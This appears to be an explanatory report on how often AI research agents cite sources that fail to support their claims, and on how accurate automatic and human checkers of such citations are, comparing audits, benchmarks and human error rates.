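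GLM-5.1, one of the three audited models, then compared each real citation with the title and abstract of the cited paper. It judged that 37.4 percent fully supported the claim, 46.7 percent partly supported it, and 15.9 percent did not support it. A judge from a different company put the unsupported share at 10.6 percent. The failure rate is therefore 11, 16 or 63 percent, depending on the judge and on whether partial support counts as a failure. The 63 percent figure is probably too high, because the full article may contain details missing from the abstract. However, checking a sample of 149 citations against the full text did not lower the unsupported share, which was 16.1 percent.

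Commercial research agents varied more. In August 2025, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine public systems. Slightly more than half were debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and experts in various fields contributed the rest. The study split each answer into statements and used GPT-5 to compare every statement with every source the system listed, whether or not the statement cited it. This separates the failure of citing a source that does not support a statement from that of making a statement that no listed source supports.

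| System, August 2025 | Citations whose source supports the statement | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1 percent | 12.5 percent |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3 percent | 74.6 percent |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1 percent | 90.2 percent |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0 percent | 97.5 percent |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3 percent | 53.6 percent |
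| GPT-5 web search | 31.4 percent | 58.9 percent |

The paper summarizes the middle column as 40 to 80 percent, a range that leaves out GPT-5's ordinary web search. It also lists Gemini at 40.3 percent in the text but 50.3 in the table. The two figures for Perplexity are hard to reconcile. If more than half of its citations are accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements have a source, then most of the accurate citations must belong to statements that the researchers set aside as irrelevant to the question. The researchers also left out the roughly 15 percent of pages that could not be read.

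The two GPT-5 rows differ by almost 50 points because the products search and cite differently, even though the model family is the same. A citation failure rate for "GPT-5" means little unless you know which product was tested.

Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models, released between late 2024 and early 2026, a web search tool and asked each for a cited report. For 12 of the 14, more than 94 percent of the links worked. Among the 11 commercial models, 81 to 96 percent of citations led to pages on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent led to pages that supported the facts cited. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on this last measure at 77 percent, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 69 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49 percent, GPT-5.4 48 percent and GPT-5 Mini 39 percent. The three open-weight models scored between 24 and 51 percent and often produced no cited report.

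These scores are not precise rankings. The paper mentions 130 questions, but the share of questions for which a model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits 30 questions per model. Claims also count as failing when the judge is uncertain. But the gap between relevance and support is too large for this to explain, and it is consistent with OpenBioRQ's results. Current systems are much better at finding a page on the right subject than at reporting its contents accurately.

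All these audits tested models that newer ones have since replaced. The most recent evidence, from November 2026, covers a narrower kind of claim, that earlier work came close to answering a research question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six models, three from OpenAI (including GPT-6 Astra) and three from Anthropic, whether anyone had already studied a research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted conference papers, which the models' searches excluded. The answers contained 43 claims that an earlier paper came close, meaning that it differed in at most one core part, such as the method or the outcome measured. An independent check found 34 of the 43 wrong because the papers differed in several core parts.

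Zyskind chose new questions, which few earlier papers could have come close to answering, so the 79 percent is not a general failure rate for current models. When the questions differed from a published study in only one part, most such claims were correct. The result does show that even the strongest public models still often overstate sources in some situations.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

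Onweller and colleagues also measured how often cited pages supported a model's claims under different limits on tool calls, such as searches and page visits. They tested seven limits, from 2 to 150 calls.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 percent | 80.0 percent |
| 10 | 45.9 percent | 74.4 percent |
| 30 | 43.0 percent | 69.2 percent |
| 50 | 38.0 percent | 61.2 percent |
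| 70 | 35.5 percent | 61.7 percent |
| 100 | 37.2 percent | 58.7 percent |
| 150 | 16.7 percent | 57.9 percent |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6, while more than 92 percent of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every level. The researchers suggest that the cause is information overload, because a model that has read many pages is more likely to mix up which page said what.

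The scoring rules could also account for part of the fall. The program compares a sentence with each of its sources separately, so a sentence that cites three articles, each supporting a different third of it, counts as three failures even though the articles together support all of it. Longer searches probably lead to more such sentences.

Applying each citation to the uncited sentences before it may have a similar effect. If longer searches produce longer passages with background and commentary, this method will compare more sentences with a source that the model did not cite for them.

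The support check may also have used shortened pages. The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters, and the paper does not specify whether the support check used more. If it did not, a figure from page 30 of a government report would count as unsupported. A model that makes 150 tool calls has more chances to find such details than one that makes two.

The judge was a language model, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. That is enough to catch gross mistakes but a weak basis for comparing two models at seven levels each. An overly strict judge would create a downward trend if it made more errors on the longer, more detailed reports that extra searching produces, but strictness alone would not.

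The paper also gives no sample sizes for this experiment. GPT-5.4's starting score of 78.6 percent would match 11 supported claims out of 14. If the sample was that small, the true rate could be anywhere between about 52 and 92 percent. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline happens between 2 and 10 calls, and most of the rest between 100 and 150, with a drop of only 9 points between 10 and 100. Claude's score declines more gradually and stops falling at around 50 calls.

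Evidence from other studies is mixed. In a much larger set of answers, Seo and colleagues found that citations misrepresented their sources slightly less often as the number of citations grew, falling from 33.7 percent in answers with up to five citations to 28.2 percent in those with more than twenty. This counts against the simple idea that models get less accurate as they cite more, but it doesn't refute the earlier result, because an answer can have many citations without a long search.

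*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides better support for the overload explanation. The study examined three open-source research agents, each made up of several language models with different jobs. Searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. The study compared sampled sentences from each component with what that component had received. Components that handled one page at a time made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of sentences, while a searcher in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarized all the pages from a query together made mistakes in 62 percent.

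Many of these errors were missing citations rather than false statements. Hirsch and colleagues traced 85 percent of the errors in AI-Q's final reports to the orchestrator. In about 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors, its material did not support what it wrote. In the rest, the material supported the sentence, but the orchestrator had left out a citation or relied on notes that had none. Telling it to avoid uncited notes and giving it original extracts instead of summaries raised citation recall by about 5 percentage points.

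Combining many pages therefore seems to cause errors. It is uncertain how many errors longer searches add, and the fall from 79 to 17 percent is weak evidence of the size of that effect. A better test would keep the number of claims fixed, show the judge whole pages, and assess all the sources cited for a sentence together.

### Citations that mislead in other ways

A source can support a claim and still be a poor basis for it. Seo and colleagues gave ten search models from five companies 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects including medicine, law, programming and personal finance. They scored 761,495 citations for accuracy, whether the type of source was suitable, and whether the page's purpose fitted the question. An advertisement cited for a factual question would fail the last test.

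By one measure, 30.6 percent of citations failed on accuracy, 27.1 percent came from an unsuitable type of source, and 5.1 percent came from a page with the wrong purpose. Of all citations, 29 percent were to blogs and social media, 21 percent to company websites, and 9 percent to research papers. In medicine, law and finance, where a bad source can do the most harm, most models cited unsuitable sources nearly twice as often as in other fields.

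The models that were best on one measure were often poor on the other. GPT-5 took only 8.0 percent of its citations from unsuitable sources, but 42.3 percent failed on accuracy. The Claude Haiku model in the test took 30.1 percent from unsuitable sources, and 12.3 percent failed on accuracy. Short blog posts are easier to cite accurately than long official reports, which may explain part of the pattern. The paper's explanation is that each company's search engine largely determines which sources a model sees. Models from the same company had similar scores, which fits this explanation, but they also share training methods.

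Readers may not be able to tell from an answer that its citations fail. All ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil. The Anthropic models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, but the Google and Perplexity models cited marketing blogs, and 80 to 100 percent of their citations failed on accuracy.

Seo and colleagues could download only 58 percent of the cited pages, and forums were the most likely to block downloads. They argue that their failure rates are therefore too low, because forums are often unsuitable sources. That is plausible for the rate of unsuitable sources, but it is little evidence of whether the missing citations were accurate.

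### Rates per claim and rates per answer

Some studies report the share of claims that fail and others the share of answers that contain at least one failure. The second number is usually much larger. If each claim fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

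| Failure rate per claim | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 10 percent | 39 percent | 87 percent |
| 5 percent | 40 percent | 92 percent | over 99 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | 99 percent | over 99 percent |

A long report will almost certainly contain an unsupported claim even if its author is very careful, so the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim is a poor measure of the quality of long documents. This share can also differ greatly between two systems with the same accuracy per claim if one writes more.

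SourceCheckup, a 2025 study of medical answers by Wu and colleagues, measured failure rates for both whole responses and individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that, for the seven language models in the study, between 50 and 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, a model from 2024, about 30 percent of individual statements were unsupported. Rates per response are higher than rates per statement because one unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail. At 30 percent per statement, a response with two independent statements would fail about half the time.

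Failures tend to cluster rather than occur independently, because a model that misreads one article may cite it for five claims. In data from Seo and colleagues, 13.1 percent of citations from a Claude Sonnet model failed on accuracy, and its answers averaged 12.7 citations. The formula predicts that 83 percent of its answers would contain such a failure, but only 62.9 percent did. Clustering is one likely reason. Another is that some answers had far fewer citations than average, so they were more likely to have no failures. The formula therefore cannot convert between the per-citation and per-answer failure rates unless the study also reports how failures and citations are distributed across answers.

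### How often human authors get citations wrong

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which people had checked about 32,000 statements in medical publications against the works they cited. They estimate that 16.9 percent of the statements were wrong in some way (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0 percent). About half of the errors were major, affecting 8.0 percent of all statements. In a typical major error, the source does not support the claim at all. For example, one article made a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited a source that did not mention the condition. Minor errors include small mistakes in a figure, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

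The error rate did not fall over the period the studies covered. The statements date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all of them predate ChatGPT, and the estimate is close to a purely human baseline.

Baethge and Jergas's overall estimate of the error rate is less precise than its confidence interval suggests. They expect the rate in a new study to fall anywhere between 5 and 46 percent, because definitions and fields differ so much. Some of the studies counted second-hand citations as errors even when the claim was correct. For the 22 studies that reported how many references they had checked but not how many statements, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of statements by assuming that papers cite each reference about 1.56 times. Those studies had an average error rate of 12.7 percent, compared with 21.5 percent in the rest. Baethge and Jergas see this as a sign that their overall estimate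 is cautious.

OpenBioRQ offers the closest comparison, since it also covers biomedicine and reports how often citations do not support the claim at all. That rate was 15.9 or 10.6 percent for AI systems, depending on the judge, compared with 8.0 percent for major errors by human authors. The AI rate was higher, but at most about twice the human rate. The comparison is rough because the human statements came from finished publications, most of them peer-reviewed, while the AI systems were open-weight models writing unedited answers to unsolved questions. A program also judged the AI answers mostly from abstracts.

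Comparing the 16.9 percent with the 23 to 61 percent of citations that failed for commercial models in the test by Onweller and colleagues would be more misleading. Their program failed a sentence if a single source did not cover all of it, while most of the medical studies used human raters who could recognize partial support and decide whether an error was serious. Nobody has yet applied the same rules to AI-written reports and human-written articles on the same questions, so the size of the gap is unknown.

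## How accurate are automatic checkers?

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested four automatic checkers on claims from eleven datasets and gave each checker the source text. On average, the checkers caught between two thirds and four fifths of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged between a tenth and a fifth of supported ones. Results on single datasets were often much better or worse, and some of the human labels used to calculate such figures are wrong.

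There are three main kinds of checker. A small entailment model takes a source text and a claim and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. Claims that score above a threshold such as 0.5 count as supported. These models are cheap to run, but most give no reasons. A general language model can do the same job when prompted with the source, the claim and instructions. It can explain its verdict, though the verdict may depend on how the prompt is worded. An agent searches the web and reads whole documents to find the evidence itself, so nobody has to supply the right passage. However, it may find the wrong one, and it costs the most to run.

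In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which fall between the first two kinds. They accept any closed question, as a general language model would, but return a probability instead of text.

### Training on synthetic errors

To train a small checker, developers need many claims that a source almost supports. Collecting real ones is slow because a person has to find and label each one. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) used GPT-4 to generate them instead.

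One method starts from a claim, such as "Nurses who napped made 30 percent fewer medication errors." A model splits the claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only in combination, such as "Nurses who did not nap made ten medication errors per 1,000 shifts" and "Nurses who napped made seven." GPT-4 then writes a document that supports the claim by including all these sentences in its own words. It also writes a version that leaves out one sentence, and checks whether the missing fact still follows from what remains. If it does, the researchers discard that document. The two versions are nearly identical, so a small model can tell them apart only by checking every fact and combining information from different sentences.

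The other method starts from a document written by a person, which makes the training text more realistic. The researchers cut the document into three parts, and GPT-4 writes a one-sentence summary of each part to use as a claim. They then delete the sentences of that part one at a time and check whether the rest still supports each fact in the claim. They also compare the claim with the other two parts, which are on the same subject but often lack the evidence.

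Tang and colleagues trained their MiniCheck models on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. The best one scored 74.7 on their benchmark and cost about one four-hundredth as much as GPT-4, which scored 75.3. AlignScore, an earlier checker trained on 4.7 million examples, scored 70.4. Splitting sentences into atomic facts before checking them, as FActScore does, made little difference to GPT-4's score and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4 points.

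### Scores on two benchmarks

Tang and colleagues built the benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, from ten existing datasets, and it now has eleven. The claims include sentences from Wikipedia, search engine answers, and summaries of news articles, interviews and meetings. Language models wrote most of them, and nobody inserted errors on purpose. People labelled each claim as supported or unsupported by a given document.

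The score is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: unsupported claims flagged and supported claims accepted. With hit rate h and false alarm rate f,

balanced accuracy = (h + 1 − f) / 2.

A checker that never flags anything scores 50 percent, no matter how rare unsupported claims are. The benchmark averages the datasets' scores without weighting them by size, so a dataset of 358 claims counts as much as one of 16,371.

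*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) is closer to citation checking. It draws on seven datasets of AI-written answers and their accompanying evidence, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. A version of GPT-3.5 with extra training on the task scored only about 80 percent. The researchers also examined more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made without this training. In about 66 percent, the model overlooked a detail or failed to make a simple inference. In another 27 percent, the annotators had seen the whole web page but the model had only an extract. A better model might not fix those errors, because the extract may lack the necessary evidence.

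Scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly since then. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes a time when a version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) beat much larger models. The table combines scores from *ThinknCheck* (2026) and from Hobbs and Hinson.

| Checker | Kind | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompted language model | 75.3 |
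| GPT-4o | Prompted language model | 75.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted language model | 77.2 |
| MiniCheck 7B | Small entailment model | 77.4 |
| ThinknCheck 1B | Small model that reasons in writing | 78.1 |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5 |
| GauntletScore | Combination of three models | 79.5 |

ThinknCheck has only 1 billion parameters, but it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. A version trained without the reasoning scored 57.5, not far above chance.

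GauntletScore asks models from different providers about each claim and counts evidence against the claim only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it, have published its verdict on every claim so others can check the score, but they keep the system secret. The score's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 78.5 to 80.5, so GauntletScore's tie with the best decision model doesn't show that either is better.

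Checkers with similar scores can make different kinds of mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson also tested each of the three models inside GauntletScore separately on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Checker | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 77.5 percent | 17.5 percent | 80.0 |
| Decision model A | 67.8 percent | 10.5 percent | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 66.6 percent | 11.0 percent | 77.8 |
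| General frontier model | 79.5 percent | 20.3 percent | 79.6 |

The general model catches 12 more of every 100 unsupported claims than decision model A, but it wrongly flags 10 more of every 100 supported ones. The two models therefore have almost the same balanced accuracy. Someone checking drug doses would probably prefer the general model, while someone with little time to follow up on flags would prefer decision model A.

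### Wrong and ambiguous labels

The best score has risen by only about four points since GPT-4, although language models have improved greatly at most other tasks. Part of the reason may be problems with the human labels used for scoring. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, re-examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including the eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged every example. When a model disagreed with the human label, three automatic judges assessed its explanation. Two of the researchers then reviewed each of the 344 examples that passed this screening.

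They found that the label was wrong in 117 cases, 159 cases were ambiguous, and the model was clearly wrong in only 68, or one in five. One ambiguous case depended on whether the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

The wrong and ambiguous labels make up 16 percent of the sample. The researchers warn against applying this figure to the full datasets, because they had already removed vague claims and balanced the labels. They also did not review examples where all four models agreed with the label, so they may have missed some errors.

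Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the checkers. MiniCheck 7B fell from second to fifth of nine, overtaken by OpenAI's o1 and two open reasoning models. The method may have favored language models, since labels were reviewed only when language models objected to them. The ranking excluded the four models that raised the objections, but similar models may well make the same ones. The study is therefore better evidence that labels affect rankings than that MiniCheck belongs in fifth place.

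Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of all but one of the language models, and o1 with these examples scored highest, at 88.7 percent. MiniCheck came within four points of it on the LLM-AggreFact examples but was 16 points behind on CoverBench, whose claims require several steps of reasoning or involve tables and other complex formats, as many claims in research reports do.

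Label errors can also limit how high a checker can score. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, 47 examples were labeled "unsupported" before the review and only 21 afterwards. If about half of the "unsupported" labels in the full set are wrong, a perfect checker would appear to miss half of the unsupported claims and would score about 75. The best published score on that set is 76.5. This is a rough calculation from a small sample, but it suggests that some of the checkers' apparent errors are errors in the labels.

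### Do scores carry over to other texts?

Ding and colleagues tested whether a checker that does well on one dataset also does well on others. They measured each checker's AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The table shows results for four of the checkers on the four main datasets.

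| Method | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA (long answers) | Stanford-GenSearch | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard entailment model | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

BERTScore beat the entailment model by a wide margin on LFQA, even though it only measures how similar the claim and the source are in wording and meaning, not whether the claim follows from the source. The entailment model may have failed because the evidence in LFQA is about three times as long as in AttributedQA, but the study could not establish the cause.

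Choosing a checker by its average score on other datasets worked badly when Ding and colleagues tested it. For each of four datasets, they picked whichever of eight automatic scorers had the best average on the other three. On average, the chosen scorer's AUROC was 0.17 below that of the best scorer for the dataset. Using MiniCheck on all four would have reduced that gap to 0.04, but the method chose MiniCheck for only two of them. For the other two, AttributedQA and LFQA, it chose a scorer that did much worse than MiniCheck. In a separate test on eight LLM-AggreFact datasets, four different scorers each came first on at least one dataset, and the entailment model's AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.95.

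Claude Opus 4.8 never came close to chance, an advantage over the cheaper scorers. But it was not the best on LFQA or Stanford-GenSearch, and it gave no usable score for 15 percent of the claims, which its figures in the table exclude. When the researchers counted each missing score as a neutral 0.5, its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.03 on every dataset.

A published accuracy figure is therefore only a rough guide to how well a checker will perform on, say, medical reports with long sources. Ding and colleagues recommend having people label a sample of the documents to be checked and comparing several checkers on that sample.

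### Agents that search and read

In all these tests, somebody supplied the evidence. DeepFact-Eval, an agent built by Huang and colleagues, has to find it. It checks one sentence of a report at a time in five steps:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes up to five search queries that cover different parts of the relevant literature.
3. It retrieves documents through Google Search, and a smaller model summarizes each one.
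4. It asks further questions about each document to extract details that the summary may have omitted. For the claim about naps, it might ask whether the 30 percent drop refers to medication errors or to all errors.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it returns to the second step, for at most two rounds of searching in total. Otherwise it gives a verdict and an explanation.

The older method is to search for each claim and judge it from snippets, the few lines of text a search engine shows under each result. Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of checker on 621 expert-labelled sentences, 120 of which contained planted errors. The sentences came from 15 reports written by research agents. The hit rates in the table are estimates calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

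| Checker | Accuracy | False alarm rate | Hit rate (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (snippets) | 55.9 percent | 59 percent | about 80 percent |
| FIRE (snippets) | 58.5 percent | 42 percent | about 60 percent |
| GPT-Researcher (general research agent) | 69.1 percent | 1 percent | about 25 percent |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4 percent | 12 percent | about 77 percent |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2 percent | 8 percent | about 81 percent |

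FIRE was the most accurate of the snippet-based checkers. These checkers reject many true claims because a sentence in a research report rarely matches a single passage. The evidence may be spread across a paper, and if the snippets don't contain it, the checker tends to label the claim unsupported.

The scoring adds to the problem because the snippet-based checkers judge each fact separately, and the researchers counted a sentence as unsupported if any of its facts failed. If a checker has an independent 85 percent chance of accepting each supported fact, a sentence with four such facts has only a 52 percent chance of passing.

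GPT-Researcher makes the opposite mistake. It reads more, but often accepts a document on the same topic as evidence for the specific claim. It approved almost every supported sentence and about three quarters of the unsupported ones. Deeper searching did not help. DeepFact-Eval is meant to prevent this by using detailed questions about the exact fact that would settle the claim.

DeepFact-Eval's lead may be somewhat exaggerated. The experts' first labels were unreliable, so the researchers had them revise the labels over three rounds after reading AI agents' verdicts and explanations. In two of the rounds, the agent was a version of DeepFact-Eval. The experts often rejected its arguments, but they were never shown any from FIRE or GPT-Researcher. This probably doesn't explain all of DeepFact-Eval's 14-point lead over the best general agent, because the lead is large and the planted errors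 did not depend on these revisions.

The test also measures something different from citation checking, because DeepFact-Eval tests a claim against the wider literature, not only against the cited source. For example, SciFact, an older benchmark, includes the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, along with an abstract that supports it. DeepFact-Eval rejected the claim because newer studies, with longer follow-up, found a higher risk of cardiovascular disease. This may be useful to know, but it is a false alarm if the question is whether the abstract supports the claim. And when a claim is true but has the wrong citation, a correct verdict from DeepFact-Eval would not reveal the citation error.

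Huang and colleagues also tried the agent on three older benchmarks. On SciFact, it agreed with 84.6 percent of the labels. After experts reviewed the disagreements, Huang and colleagues estimated its accuracy at 94.7 percent. The review left out cases where the agent and the label agreed, so it could only raise the score. The true accuracy is probably between the two figures.

Web search does not guarantee that a checker will find good evidence. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims rated by the website PolitiFact. Leading models did poorly even with reasoning and web search, and curated evidence helped more, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. The models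 had to rate each claim's accuracy on a scale with several levels, which is harder than deciding whether one source supports it. But the results suggest that finding the right evidence is a large part of the difficulty.

### When checker and writer make the same mistakes

A model that misreads a table while writing a report may misread it in the same way while checking the report. It could then catch a much smaller share of its own errors than of the errors in a benchmark. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised this concern early, in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*. GPT-4 was about 85 percent accurate at judging answers from New Bing, but they warned that the result might be biased because New Bing itself ran on GPT-4.

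Using several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 20 percent of unsupported claims. If their errors are independent, only 4 percent get past both, but if they miss exactly the same claims, 20 percent still do.

Models from different companies are not independent either. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other at 0.83 but with the human labels at only about 0.47. They may make the same mistakes, or they may both be right where the human labels are wrong. The review by Seo, Han and colleagues shows that wrong labels are common enough to explain some of the gap. Either way, agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it appears.

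The results of Hobbs and Hinson are consistent with this. On their sample, the best single model had a balanced accuracy of 79.6. Combining three models from different providers raised it to 80.0, a gain within the margin of error. The gain should have been bigger if the models' errors were independent, although the way GauntletScore combines the answers may also have limited it. Agreement was more informative when the models were confident. The two decision models confidently agreed that 5,911 of the 29,320 claims were supported, and they were right about 98.7 percent of them, though many of those claims were probably easy to judge.

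A model is not always lenient when it checks its own work. In OpenBioRQ, GLM-5.1 judged a set of citations that included its own and rejected more of them than a judge from another company did. None of these studies isolates the effect of similarity. Researchers would have to collect unsupported claims from several models and compare how often each model catches its own errors with how often it catches the other models' errors.

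Shared errors could become a bigger problem if developers use a checker to train the writing model. In the ALCE experiment, choosing the answer the checker scored highest raised the checker's score about twice as much as the score from human raters. Training on a checker's verdicts could have a similar effect and leave mainly the errors the checker cannot detect.

### What a flag and a pass mean

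Flags are less reliable when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose a checker with a hit rate of 85 percent and a false alarm rate of 15 percent reviews a report with 300 claims. Its balanced accuracy is 85 percent, higher than any checker's average on LLM-AggreFact.

| | 25 percent of claims unsupported | 2 percent of claims unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 75 | 6 |
| Supported claims | 225 | 294 |
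| Correct flags | 64 | 5 |
| False flags | 34 | 44 |
| Unsupported claims that pass | 11 | 1 |
| Supported claims that pass | 191 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65 percent | 10 percent |
| Share of passed claims that are unsupported | 5.6 percent | 0.4 percent |

If b is the share of claims that are unsupported, the share of flags that are correct is

hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

About two in three flags are correct in the poor report, but only one in ten is correct in the good one, where a reader who checks all 49 flags will find about five unsupported claims. Half of this checker's flags are correct when 15 percent of claims are unsupported. For half to be correct in the good report, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 15 to about 1.7 percent with the same hit rate. GPT-Researcher had a false alarm rate that low, but it caught only about a quarter of the unsupported claims.

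The same thing happens with real data. RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, has 16,371 claims, of which about 8 percent are unsupported. GauntletScore does well on it, catching 90.8 percent of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagging 15.1 percent of the supported ones. That comes to about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 false ones, so about two thirds of the flags are wrong.

A less strict checker would raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. If a checker returns a score, lowering the threshold for support makes it less strict, but Tang and colleagues note that most scores lie near the ends of the scale, so small changes to the threshold have little effect. Another option is to run a second checker on the flagged claims. In the good report, a second checker with the same rates and independent errors would leave about four correct flags and seven false ones. If it made the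 same errors as the first, all 49 flags would remain.

A pass is more reliable when errors are rare, but mainly because most claims were supported to begin with. In the good report, 98 percent of all claims are supported, compared with 99.6 percent of those that pass. A pass is more informative in the poor report, where it raises the chance that a claim is supported from 75 to 94 percent. However, 11 unsupported claims also pass, and nothing distinguishes them from the 191 supported claims that pass.

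These calculations assume that the hit rate stays the same as errors become rarer, which may not be true. In the five LLM-AggreFact datasets where more than 40 percent of claims are unsupported, GauntletScore caught 85 to 93 percent of the unsupported claims. In the six where less than 30 percent are unsupported, it caught only 58 to 73 percent, except in RAGTruth. Careful writing may contain subtler errors, such as one wrong date in an otherwise accurate summary. But wrong labels could produce the same pattern, because a few supported claims mislabelled as unsupported lower the measured hit rate more when few claims are unsupported. If the errors are subtler, the checker in the example would find fewer than five of the six unsupported claims in the good report and still raise about 44 false alarms.

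## How accurate are people at checking, and do they check?

In one detailed test, experts who checked reports in their own fields missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. Outside such tests, people who get answers from AI systems rarely open the sources. Human checking matters even where programs do most of the checking, because people usually make the final decision and because human labels are the standard for measuring the programs' accuracy.

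### Experts checking reports in their own fields

Huang and colleagues, who built the DeepFact-Eval checker, also measured how well people do the same job. Their experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the area they checked. The test covered 15 reports, three per expert, so there were probably about five experts.

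Each expert wrote six research questions, and three research agents wrote reports on them. From each agent, the expert then chose the report they felt most confident checking. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favoring those central to the report's argument and those an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. The experts judged each claim against the wider literature, not only the cited source.

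Among the 621 sampled claims, the researchers hid 143 test claims with known answers. They made 120 of these by inserting an error into a real sentence. One error swapped two papers, so each was credited with the other's finding. Another raised the number of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third made persistence the main factor in language learners' listening scores, when the original sentence called it one of several. The other 23 were narrow statements that a language model and then a person had confirmed against the cited source.

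Working without AI, the experts judged 87 of the 143 test claims correctly (60.8 percent). They knew that there were hidden tests and that their full payment depended on passing them, and they reported high confidence in their verdicts.

The experts' low score mostly reflects missed errors, because 120 of the 143 test claims contained a planted error. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84 percent. If the experts accepted all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53 percent. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87, or 73 percent. The true rate is probably nearer the lower figure, since people who miss many errors seldom reject every correct claim.

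Some of the errors may have been harder to catch than an ordinary bad citation. In two of the paper's three examples, the altered sentence lacks the link that the original had. If the experts saw the sentences without links, they had to find the right source themselves.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians did worse, catching only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians noticed missing information about as often as wrong information. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges on clinical notes and found that most scored a flawed note below its correct version 79 to 94 percent of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when something was missing (chance is 50 percent). This suggests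 that people can add something to an automatic check even if they catch fewer errors overall, because a claim can also mislead by leaving out a caveat.

### Rechecking with an AI checker's evidence

In the three audit rounds that followed, the researchers returned a claim to the expert only if an AI agent disagreed with its current label, and they included the agent's explanation. They told the expert to change the label only if the agent had the stronger evidence. The experts did not know how good each agent was, but they had been told that both the agents' judgments and their own earlier labels contained mistakes.

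| Round | AI agent | Claims that needed expert work | Share of total expert time | Accuracy on test claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5 percent | 60.8 percent |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1 percent | 80.4 percent |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7 percent | 85.3 percent |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7 percent | 90.9 percent |

After the first audit round, the experts still scored below the 84 percent they would have got by rejecting everything. Their final score was 90.9 percent, which means 13 wrong verdicts. Even if all 13 were missed errors, the experts caught 89 percent of the planted errors.

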